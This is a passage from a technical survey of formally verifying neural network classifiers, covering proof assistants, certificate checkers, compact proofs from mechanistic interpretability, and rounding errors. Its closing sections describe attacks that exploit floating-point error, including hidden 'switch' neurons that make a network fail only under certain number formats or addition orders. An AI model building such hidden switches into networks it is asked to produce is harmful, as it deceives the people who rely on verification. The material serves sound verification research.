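The formalisation represents networks both as graphs of neurons and as sequences of layers. The layer model has a list version, which runs faster, and a matrix version, which suits general mathematics better. Brucker and Stell proved that the two versions give the same output for every network whose layers fit together and every input of the right length. Testing could not establish this, since there are infinitely many networks. They also proved general facts about how fast outputs can change. If a layer's weight matrix has norm at most C, and its activation function changes at most D times as fast as its input, the layer's output changes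 at most C × D times as fast as its input. This is the kind of limit that Lipschitz networks use to certify robustness.

### Four arrows and four lemmas

The simplest classification theorems in the formalisation concern a network that classifies the direction of an arrow in a 3 × 3 image. It has nine inputs, three hidden neurons and four output scores, with 39 weights and seven biases. Its activation function leaves every number unchanged, so each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

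The definition `classify_as` states the property for one input. In slightly simplified notation:

```
classify_as xs n = (Option.bind (predict compass xs) pos_of_max = Some n)
```

`predict` computes the scores, and `pos_of_max` returns the position of the largest score (the argmax), counting from 0. `Some n` means a result exists and equals n. If the input doesn't have exactly nine pixels, `predict` returns `None` and `classify_as` is false for every class, so a badly formatted image can't satisfy the property.

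For the northwest arrow, whose pixels are 1, 1, 1 in the top row, 1, 1, 0 in the middle and 1, 0, 1 at the bottom, the weights in the graph version of the example give hidden values of about 0.826, 1.177 and 1.671. The score of class 0 is then

0.0411 × 0.826 + 0.1486 × 1.177 + 0.2446 × 1.671 + 0.4792 ≈ 1.10

The other scores come from the same hidden values with different weights:

| Arrow | Pixels, row by row | Scores of classes 0 to 3 | Required class | Margin |
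|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 111, 110, 101 | 1.10, −1.37, −1.69, −0.88 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Northeast | 111, 011, 101 | 1.13, 5.89, 1.68, −8.22 | 1 | 4.20 |
| Southeast | 101, 011, 111 | 0.84, −1.49, 3.48, −2.22 | 2 | 2.64 |
| Southwest | 101, 110, 111 | 0.81, −8.75, 0.10, 5.12 | 3 | 4.32 |

Brucker and Stell prove one lemma for each row. The lemma for northwest is `classify_as (compass!0) 0`, where `compass!0` is the first image in the data file. Together, the four lemmas prove the finite-set property for a set of four images. All the margins are far larger than the differences between exact and 32-bit arithmetic in a network of this size.

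The lemmas cover four of the 512 black-and-white images of this size. The network has no class for "no arrow", so it also assigns a direction to each of the other 508, for example classifying a blank image as northwest.

### One theorem for a whole list

Writing a lemma for each image would be tedious for a test set of 10,000. Another definition, `ensure_testdata_max_list`, takes a list of inputs, a network and a list of labels, and states the property for all of them. Each label is itself a list of numbers, such as [0, 1, 0] for the second of three classes. The definition works as follows:

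1. Pair the first input with the first label, the second with the second, and so on.
2. Run the network on each input. If there is no output, the condition for that pair is false.
3. Otherwise, require the largest score to be in the same position as the largest number in the label.
4. Join the conditions for all pairs with "and".

Brucker and Stell proved this property of the 2 × 2 line classifier for a list of test images. The classifier has 131 weights and biases and one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

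### Simplification, normalization and compiled code

Brucker and Stell proved the theorem about lines with Isabelle's simplifier and the four arrow lemmas with a command called `eval`, which runs compiled code. The proofs therefore depend on different software, even though the theorem and the lemmas look alike.

The simplifier replaces parts of a statement with equal but simpler expressions until only "True" remains. Each replacement uses an equation that Isabelle has already proved, and the kernel checks each step. *theory Evaluation*, in Isabelle's documentation, rates this as the most trustworthy way to evaluate an expression. Methods closer to the machine are faster, and methods that rely on a large, configurable infrastructure are more fragile.

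A second method, normalization by evaluation, translates the expression into a program, runs it and translates the result back. *A Compiled Implementation of Normalization by Evaluation* (Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow, 2012) presents a formal model of an implementation of this method and verifies it in Isabelle. A user still has to trust that the real program matches the model and that the compiler is correct.

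With `eval`, Isabelle's code generator translates the definitions into a Standard ML program, which Isabelle compiles and runs. If the program returns "true", Isabelle accepts the lemma without the kernel checking the individual steps. The code generator can also produce OCaml, Haskell and Scala (Haftmann, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2025, *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories*).

| Method | Who checks the calculation | Trusted software besides the kernel |
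|---|---|---|
| Isabelle, `simp` | the kernel, step by step | none |
| Isabelle, `normalization` | nobody | the translation in both directions, the compiler |
| Isabelle, `eval` | nobody | the code generator and its settings, the compiler |
| Lean, `decide` | the kernel, by repeating it | none |
| Lean, `native_decide` | nobody | Lean's compiler and built-in fast routines |

Brucker and Stell warn that `eval` is often much faster than the alternatives but is safe only if the code generator's settings are safe. One theory in Isabelle's library makes generated programs use floating-point numbers in place of real numbers. Rounding can then make different numbers look equal or equal expressions look different, and the theory ends with a proof of "False" to show the danger. A classifier theorem proved with those settings would be worthless, because any statement can be proved from "False".

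The import command has its own option for the proofs it generates, and setting it to `sorry` accepts the required facts without proof. A reader should therefore check the settings as well as the theorem's statement. Lean's `#print axioms` command helps by listing the assumptions behind a theorem. For a proof by `native_decide`, these include the assumption that the compiler is correct.

MLCert, a system built in Coq, bounds a classifier's expected error on new data in terms of its error on a finite training or test set. Coq checks the proof of the bound. The learning procedures run as programs that Coq extracts from their definitions, so trusting such a program also means trusting the extraction.

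### Correct proofs about wrong definitions

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but it can't check that a definition matches its name or its author's intention. Several definitions in the formalisation don't match one or the other.

The list property pairs inputs with labels using `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list. With 16 images and 12 labels, the property therefore covers only the first 12 images, and with an empty list of labels it holds for every network. The theorem about the line classifier does not state that its two lists have the same length, so a reader has to count the entries in the data files to check. The property also allows labels of the wrong form. When several numbers tie for the largest, `pos_of_max` returns the first position, so the label [0, 0, 0], which marks no class, is treated as class 0.

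Definitions that seem to do the same job can also give different results when scores tie. `pos_of_max'`, a variant of `pos_of_max`, numbers the scores, sorts them from smallest to largest, reverses the list and takes the first entry. Isabelle's sorting function keeps equal entries in their original order, so after the reversal the last of the tied scores comes first. For the logits (2.3, 2.3, −0.4), `pos_of_max` returns 0 and `pos_of_max'` returns 1. `classify_as` uses `pos_of_max`, so it resolves ties in favor of the lowest index. A third definition, `argmax`, returns a list with a 1 for every largest score.

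Another pair of definitions measures the gap between the largest score and the next one. The version for lists removes one copy of the largest score and compares it with the largest score that remains, so a tie gives 0. The version for matrices treats the scores as a set, so removing the largest value removes every tied copy. On (2.3, 2.3, −0.4) it compares 2.3 with −0.4 and returns 2.7, so a positive result does not rule out a tie for the largest score.

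The clearest mistake is in `pos_of_min'`, which should return the position of the smallest score. Its definition relies on `posmin_of'`, whose body is identical to that of its counterpart for the maximum, down to the reversal of the sorted list. It therefore returns the position of the largest score:

| Definition | Result for (2.3, 2.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|
| `pos_of_max` | 0 |
| `pos_of_max'` | 1 |
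| `argmax` | (1, 1, 0) |
| Lead of the largest score, lists | 0 |
| Lead of the largest score, matrices | 2.7 |
| `pos_of_min'` | 1, although the smallest score is at position 2 |

None of the arrow lemmas depends on the faulty definition. But some collision-avoidance networks take the action with the lowest score, and someone who verified such a network with `pos_of_min'` would get a valid theorem about the wrong action.

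In the arrow example, the theory file for lists contains two different networks, one imported and one written by hand. The first weight is about 0.668 in the imported network and about −0.287 in the hand-written one. Brucker and Stell prove that the two networks are equal in the graph version of the example, but the list version has no such lemma. Working through the arithmetic with the hand-written weights gives class 3 for the southeast arrow and class 2 for the southwest arrow, so two of the four lemmas would be false for that network. The lemmas are true because they refer to the imported network, which a reader can tell only from the name in the statement.

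Proving simple facts about a definition is a good way to catch such errors. For `pos_of_max`, Brucker and Stell prove that no score in the list exceeds the one at the returned position. The matching lemma for `pos_of_min'`, that no score is smaller, could not have been proved, because for (2.1, 2.3, −0.4) the definition returns position 1, which holds the largest score. Adding the condition that the two lists have equal length would fix the list property.

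### TorchLean's shared graph

Importing a network into a proof assistant creates a second copy, and an engineer then has to show that the copy matches the original. TorchLean, a framework in Lean, avoids some of this duplication by using one definition for both running a network and proving theorems about it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network usually passes through several formats before it reaches a verifier, and each conversion may change its meaning. If a conversion gets the padding around images wrong, for example, a robustness proof may be valid but apply to a different calculation from the one in use.

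In TorchLean, the user writes a network in a style similar to PyTorch, and the framework turns it into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, with a fixed mathematical meaning. Evaluating the nodes in order gives the meaning of the whole network. The type of each array includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network with mismatched layers before it runs.

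The same graph can work with different kinds of numbers:

- With exact real numbers, it defines the ideal network that most theorems describe.
- With intervals, it performs interval bound propagation.
- With TorchLean's own definition of 32-bit arithmetic, it computes rounded results bit by bit, including special values such as infinity.

The last option is useful for argmax theorems, because a proof about exact scores can overlook a tie or a change of order caused by rounding. Lean also has built-in 32-bit numbers, but the kernel can't calculate with them. George and colleagues therefore defined the arithmetic themselves, in a form that Lean can reason about. They proved that, as long as no infinities or other special values appear, its basic operations agree with a simpler model that computes each result exactly and then rounds it. Applying this to a given processor requires the separate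 assumption that the processor follows the same definition.

TorchLean can also run on graphics processors, but the shared definition does not remove the gap there because the fast routines are ordinary C and CUDA code outside Lean's logic. George and colleagues treat the routines' agreement with the graph as something to test or assume, not as proved.

### Checking proofs that other programs find

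Finding a proof can take hours, but checking one often takes only simple arithmetic. A fast verifier can therefore search for the proof and record it as a certificate, which a small program then checks. The verifier doesn't have to be free of bugs, because the checker rejects any wrong certificate.

The two-score layer shows what a certificate can look like. Suppose that a is at least 0.45, and that the solver is looking for an input on which class 2 ties or wins. This would require a − b ≥ 2a − b, or −a ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives:

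(a) + (−a) ≥ 0.45 + 0, or 0 ≥ 0.45

This is false, so no such input exists. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 1, applied to the inequalities before adding them. By Farkas's lemma, whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some choice of non-negative multipliers produces a contradiction of this kind. For a ReLU network, the solver splits the problem into cases and gives multipliers for each one. The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each ends in a contradiction. Each case is easy to check, but a hard problem can have a very large number of them.

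Marabou, a solver that grew out of Reluplex, can write certificates of this kind. Its first checker was a C++ program, which could have bugs and rounding errors just as the solver could. A later checker runs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and its developers used the prover to show that the checker accepts only valid certificates. Yang and colleagues also pair their solver for binarized networks with a separate checker.

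TorchLean accepts certificates from α,β-CROWN. Such a certificate contains bounds for each node and the choices that the verifier made at each ReLU, and the checker recomputes the bounds from the graph. The aim is a theorem of the form "if the checker accepts certificate C for graph G, then G has the property". George and colleagues tested several methods on 30 robustness tasks for MNIST networks in the style of VNN-COMP:

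| Program | Method | Properties shown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | linear bounds with tuning | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| external, ordinary processor | linear bounds with tuning | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| external, graphics processor | linear bounds with tuning | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external programs settled more than twice as many tasks, but their results count as TorchLean claims only after Lean has checked the certificates. Even the Lean results depend on more than the kernel, because the test used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed.

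Checking certificates takes very little time for small networks. George and colleagues also tested a single-layer classifier with 64 inputs and ten scores on 8 × 8 images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, so the finite-set property does not hold for that test set. The checker certified 318 images as robust when each pixel could change by up to 0.02. It took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average, or about a hundredth of a second for all 360.

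Exact 32-bit arithmetic takes far longer. In another experiment, George and colleagues ran one stage of a search for errors in a neural controller, first in PyTorch and then with TorchLean's own 32-bit numbers. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. Jia and Rinard's large network took 0.866 seconds to evaluate all 860,672 points of the collision-avoidance grid. If exhaustive evaluation slowed down by the same factor, that pass would take about 19 hours.

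## Shorter proofs from knowledge of the network's internals

A proof assistant saves no computation if the proof still evaluates every input. Someone who knows how a network arrives at its answers may be able to prove the result for many inputs with one argument. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of trained weights to describe, in terms a person can follow, the algorithm they carry out. A compact proof uses such a description to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of inputs that get the required class. A lower bound of 1 proves that every input in the set gets that class.

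Each of these proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given any weights, returns a lower bound on the accuracy of the network with those weights. The second is a run of that program on one network. Nearly all the length is in the run, so the researchers measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. Exhaustive evaluation gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations. A program that always returns 0 takes almost none, but its bound gives no information because accuracy is never below 0.

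### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The networks in the main experiment take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. For (3, 20, 18, 5), the required class is 20. There are 64 classes and 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences. On average, a network classified 99.92% of all inputs correctly and about 13,000 incorrectly.

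Each network is a transformer cut down to a single attention head, with 8,320 weights in all. The head divides its attention among the four numbers in shares that add up to 1. Each number contributes to the 64 class scores in proportion to its share. The weights turned out to implement a two-step method:

1. The head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4.
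2. The head copies what it attends to. With full attention, a number raises the score of its own class about 22 points above the others, on average.

In (3, 20, 18, 5), the 20 gets about 92% of the attention and the 18 about 8%, with almost nothing left for the 3 and the 5. Sequences with several numbers just below the largest are harder. In (19, 19, 19, 20), the 20 gets only 53% and the three 19s share 47%, so class 20 leads class 19 by roughly 0.07 × 22 = 1.5 points. The network also has a direct path from the last number to the scores, which bypasses the head. Its contributions are typically about 2.5 points, so they could overturn that lead.

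The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the effect of position on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers below 7.

### The cubic proof

The main shortcut is called the cubic proof because its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It has four steps:

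1. **Group the sequences.** All sequences in a group have the same largest number, the same last number and the same count of smaller numbers in the first three places. In one group, for example, the largest number is 40, the last is 12, and two of the first three are below 40. This group has 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences.
2. **Keep only the sequences with at most three distinct numbers.** In the example, these contain one 40, the final 12 and two copies of some number t from 0 to 39. That leaves 40 values of t to check.
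3. **Assume the worst about the rest.** The program checks two extreme arrangements instead of every order, and adds the most harm that position could do. It also adds the most harm that the direct path could do, even if the direct path favours a different wrong class from the one the head favours.
4. **Count what the checks settle.** If n values of t pass, the network is right on every sequence in the group whose two smaller numbers are both among those n values. There are 3n² such sequences.

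If all 40 values pass, the proof covers the whole group. If the values 38 and 39 fail, it covers 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences and leaves 468 unproven.

The second step needs a justification, since most sequences in the group contain two different smaller numbers. Take a wrong class and ask how far it leads the right one. Suppose that the 40 has an attention weight of 12 and puts the wrong class 20 points behind. A smaller number x has a weight of 4 and puts it 20 points ahead, and another, y, has a weight of 1 and puts it 5 points behind. Ignoring the last number, the wrong class's lead is a weighted average:

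| Smaller numbers | Lead of the wrong class |
|---|---|
| x and x | (−240 + 80 + 80) / 20 = −4 |
| x and y | (−240 + 80 − 5) / 17 ≈ −9.7 |
| y and y | (−240 − 5 − 5) / 14 ≈ −17.9 |

The mixed sequence always falls between the other two. Adding the numerators and the denominators of the first and last fractions gives −330/34, which equals the middle fraction, −165/17, and a fraction formed this way lies between the two it came from. So if the classifier outputs the right class for two copies of x and for two copies of y, it also does so for one of each. When attention also depends on position, the same argument works with a weighted sum.

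For the full set of 16,777,216 sequences, the program makes 178,816 of these checks. Many of them share intermediate results, which it calculates once and stores.

### Cost and tightness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: exhaustive evaluation, the cubic proof and 100 "sub-cubic" variants that require less computation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of these strategies.

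| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Sequences not proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 (exact) | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 10.9 million |

The cubic proof leaves up to about 787,000 sequences unsettled. The network gets about 13,000 of them wrong and the other 774,000 or so right, but the proof can't verify the correct ones.

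The figure of 2⁴⁷ operations for exhaustive evaluation looks like an overestimate. It works out to 8.4 million operations per sequence, while a network with 8,320 weights should need fewer than 100,000. The cubic proof may therefore take about 50,000 times fewer operations than exhaustive evaluation, rather than 4 million times fewer.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of the largest number, the last number and a third number. It has to check them in pairs and add up the worst cases, which may contradict each other. The same problem arose with the two-part classifier whose parts share the bit x₂, where bounding each part separately gave a lower bound of −4 for a total that was always 1.

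The averaging trick reduces this loss. Suppose the first part of a sum depends on x and y, and the second on y and z. The program averages the second part over z, adds that average to the first part, and bounds only the remainder separately. In the two-part classifier, the second part depends on x₂ alone, so the program moves all of it into the first part and the bound becomes exact. For the max-of-four networks, the trick doubles the proved accuracy.

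The bound also depends on how well the description fits the network. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the head's table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. On average, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table. Networks where it was stronger relative to the next pattern tended to have better bounds, even for proofs of the same length.

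### Longer sequences and smaller sets

Nobody needs a shortcut for four numbers. At a microsecond per sequence, running all of them would take 17 seconds. Gross and colleagues chose this length so that they could compare their bounds with the exact accuracy. The cubic proof is more useful for longer sequences, where it took under two minutes:

| Numbers in the sequence | Possible sequences | Proved accuracy |
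|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 88.4% |

None of these bounds proves that the network gives the required class on every input. No proof could do this for a typical max-of-four network, because the network makes mistakes. But the program checks inputs in groups, and if every check for a group passes, it proves that the network gives the required class on every input in that group.

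Let S be the set of all four-number sequences whose largest number is 40, so the required class is always 40. S has 41⁴ − 40⁴ = 265,761 members, and the cubic proof covers them with 3,361 checks. If all the checks pass, the network outputs 40 for every sequence in S, even if it makes mistakes on other inputs.

If some checks fail, an engineer can run the unsettled sequences one by one to get a complete list of the errors. For the full max-of-four set, this means running less than 5% of the inputs on average. For sequences of 20 numbers it is impractical, because the unsettled 11.6% is about 1.5 × 10³⁵ sequences.

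### Modular addition and permutations

The max-of-four networks have no ReLU neurons, which make up a large part of most networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with 512 ReLU neurons. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The trained networks get all of the only 3,481 possible inputs right. The researchers wanted to bound what the neurons do without running the networks on those inputs.

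The networks represent numbers as angles. In the networks that fit the researchers' description, the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle. The exact area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a class and k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The area is largest when c is the correct sum.

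The curve is never steeper than 2, so at any point a rectangle's height differs from the curve's by at most twice the distance from that point to where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these errors gives a bound that holds for every input, and the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For the main network, Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. These bounds apply to the neurons' output, so they don't prove which class the network outputs.

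Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain bounds on accuracy. Their networks take two reorderings of five objects and output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 inputs. The proof compares the real network with an idealised one:

1. Build a network that follows the researchers' description exactly.
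2. Calculate its margin. Because of the symmetry of the task, the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count an input as proved if the margin is larger than that difference.

For example, suppose the right class's score leads by 5 in the idealised network. If the real network raises any wrong class's score by at most 2 and lowers the right class's score by at most 1, the right class still leads by at least 2.

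The compact proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The gap should widen for larger groups of reorderings, because the compact proof's time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to run every input grows with the cube. The proved lower bound on accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and 0 for about half. In one example the bound was 100%, which proves that the network outputs the correct class for all 14,400 inputs.

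A bound of 0 meant that the proof had failed, not that the network was inaccurate, since exhaustive evaluation gave an average accuracy of 100%. In many of these cases, Wu and colleagues found that the weights did not match their description. They also tried to base a proof on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, but got no useful bound for any of the 100 networks. They caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have used looser estimates than necessary.

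In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations of networks. Jaburi also worked on the reordering proofs.

### How worst-case errors compound

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small errors as a major obstacle. The attention table in their networks is the product of four matrices. Replacing the whole table with its strongest pattern introduces little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately would take less computation, but the proof would then have to cover the case where the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

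Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error bound grows from layer to layer:

e_l ≤ K_l × e_(l−1) + d_l

Here e_l is the error after layer l, K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and d_l is the new error the simplified description adds there. If every layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two, 0.13 after three and about 295 after ten.

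The actual errors may largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

### Attempts on larger networks

So far, researchers have had to write a new proof for each task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a way to automate this using a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to represent the activity in many layers of the first with one shared list of features, which are recurring patterns in that activity. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on.

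The main test was on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The errors were too large to give a useful bound for the whole model, but the bounds within individual neuron layers were not vacuous. One source of error is that the proof treats the strongest feature acting on a neuron as if it acted alone, even though several features act on the same neuron. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. The explicit formula covers only the neuron layers, so a complete proof would also need formulas for attention and normalisation.

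*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers pretrained transformers, but it certifies what an internal mechanism, such as an attention head, does throughout a small region around one input. This guarantee is closer to robustness certification and does not bound accuracy over a finite set.

### Heuristic estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case may avoid the problem of compounding errors. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100. If the signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 1. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes such independence until there is a reason to doubt it.

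The Alignment Research Center, which funded the max-of-four work, has developed this approach. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies it to networks with random weights, made only of ordinary neuron layers. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs. For wide networks, its estimates were significantly better than those from random sampling.

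The Alignment Research Center made beating random sampling its main research goal in 2025, according to its *Competing with sampling*. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, called the matching sampling principle. It holds that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Competing with sampling* explains that people would not need to understand this structure, because an algorithm would read the description of it, which could be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

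A heuristic estimate can be wrong even if every calculation in it is right. The errors might be unrelated on most inputs but all push towards the same wrong class on one input sequence. An estimate that assumes the errors are independent could miss that sequence, so an estimated error rate of zero does not prove that the classifier outputs the given class for every input in the set.

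## Whether the proof holds for the program in use

Most solver results and most theorems in proof assistants concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the program in use rounds after almost every operation. The program can therefore output a different class from the one proved, even if the proof is correct about the exact network.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the scale. A 16-bit format called bfloat16, common in language models, keeps only eight binary digits, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format in two different orders:

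- With the small numbers first, 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- With the 1 in the middle, 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With 32-bit numbers, the two orders give the same result for this sum, though not for every sum.

The difference can change a classifier's output. In every row of the table, class 1 has the larger exact score, and the program adds the terms from left to right.

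| Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Exact margin of class 1 | Computed scores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 | 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078125 and 1 | class 1 |
| 0.0016 + 1 + 0.0027 | 1 | 0.0043 | 1 and 1 | tie |
| 0.0016 + 1 + 0.0027 | 0.0016 + 0.0025 + 1 | 0.0002 | 1 and 1.0078125 | class 2 |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of addition usually varies because the batch size varies. With a large batch, each processor core can add up whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. Many people assume the order varies because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but this is rarely the reason. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly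 the same bits every time.

In one of the lab's examples, a program multiplies the same row of numbers by a matrix twice, once with the row by itself and once with the row in a batch of 2,048. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms can be as large as a million.

### How large a margin is safe

Suppose that rounding changes each score by at most e. The computed score of the required class c is then at least f_c(x) − e, and the computed score of a rival j is at most f_j(x) + e. The computed lead is therefore at least

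(f_c(x) − e) − (f_j(x) + e) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) − 2e

If the exact margin over every rival class is above 2e, where e bounds the error in each computed score, the program outputs class c. A margin of exactly 2e isn't enough, because the two scores could tie. For example, exact scores of 2.3 and 2.1, with an error of 0.1 in each, could both be computed as 2.2.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) proves a version of this rule for comparing two setups. If no score differs by more than ε between them, every input with a margin above 2ε in the first setup keeps its class in the second. If each setup's scores are known only to be within e of the exact scores, the two setups can differ by up to 2e, so the measured margin must exceed 4e.

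Finding e is difficult. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most (n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values), whatever the order of the additions. The value of u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16. If 1,001 terms have absolute values that add up to 100, the bound is about 0.006 with 32-bit numbers. If the program rounds every partial sum to bfloat16, the bound is about 390, which is useless. A deep network also passes each layer's errors on to the next. The largest difference observed in a few thousand runs is usually much smaller than the calculated bound, but it is not a proved limit.

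### Attacks on verified networks

An attacker can search for inputs whose margin is smaller than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 and ran both with five different PyTorch implementations of the convolution layers. The attack has three steps:

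1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Have the verifier find the altered image on which the required class has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image, keeping those that reduce the lead, until the program outputs another class.

The resulting image is inside the region that MIPVerify had certified as safe. Jia and Rinard tried the attack on 32 images from each dataset with all five implementations, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Every implementation failed at least seven times. The one that used the Winograd algorithm, a faster method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

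CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds happened to leave room for rounding error. To make CROWN certify a false result, Jia and Rinard built a network in which rounding activated a neuron that CROWN had proved could never be active. The effect was tiny, but later layers can multiply it by ten million so that the scores look normal.

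Proving robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary does not reliably solve the problem, because an attacker who chooses the weights can make the effect of rounding error as large as they like. Jia and Rinard suggest quantization instead. If every weight is a multiple of one step size and every neuron's output is a multiple of another, each exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two. As long as the rounding error is less than half that product, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. The whole-number condition of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gives exact sums, by preventing rounding errors.

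*No Soundness in the Real World* describes a more direct attack, which hides a switch in the network. The simplest switch is a neuron that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ from it gives 0. With 64-bit numbers, the result is 1. A network can compute this difference, then classify normally if it is 1 and give wrong answers if it is 0. One such network had 98.11% accuracy on the MNIST test images with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

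Three other switches depend on the order of addition. The hardest to detect, Order 3, adds 512 ones, then a very large number ω, and then subtracts ω. From left to right, the result is 512. If the program starts with ω, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic normally allows for rounding, but a verifier that adds from left to right gets an interval containing only 512 because it doesn't account for other orders.

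The researchers tested eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images:

| Verifiers | Precision switch | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

All eight missed the precision switch and Order 3. The second group probably succeeded on Order 2 by luck, because of wider intervals or a different order of addition inside the verifier. Interval arithmetic is reliable if it follows the program's exact order and number format. When the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which the researchers suspect is NP-hard.

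A configuration can also trigger these switches by accident. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the Order 1 network was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. None of the tested environments triggered Order 3, but nothing guarantees that a future one won't.

### What a complete run covers

Exhaustive evaluation on the target machine avoids many of these failures because it checks the classes that the program outputs after rounding. The run would expose a precision switch if it used the same number format as the installed program. The images from the first attack are a threat only if they belong to S, in which case the run would include them.

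The guarantee holds only under the conditions in which the check was run. If an engineer checked the Order 1 network on batches of ten images to save time, then installed it in a program that handles images one at a time, the network would pass the check but misclassify almost every image in use.

| What differs | Proof about exact arithmetic | Complete run on the target machine |
|---|---|---|
| The program rounds its scores | may not hold | still holds |
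| The verifier makes rounding errors | may be wrong | no verifier involved |
| A hidden switch responds to the installed number format | may miss it | exposes it |
| The batch size changes after the check | may not hold | may not hold |
| The processor or library changes after the check | may not hold | may not hold |

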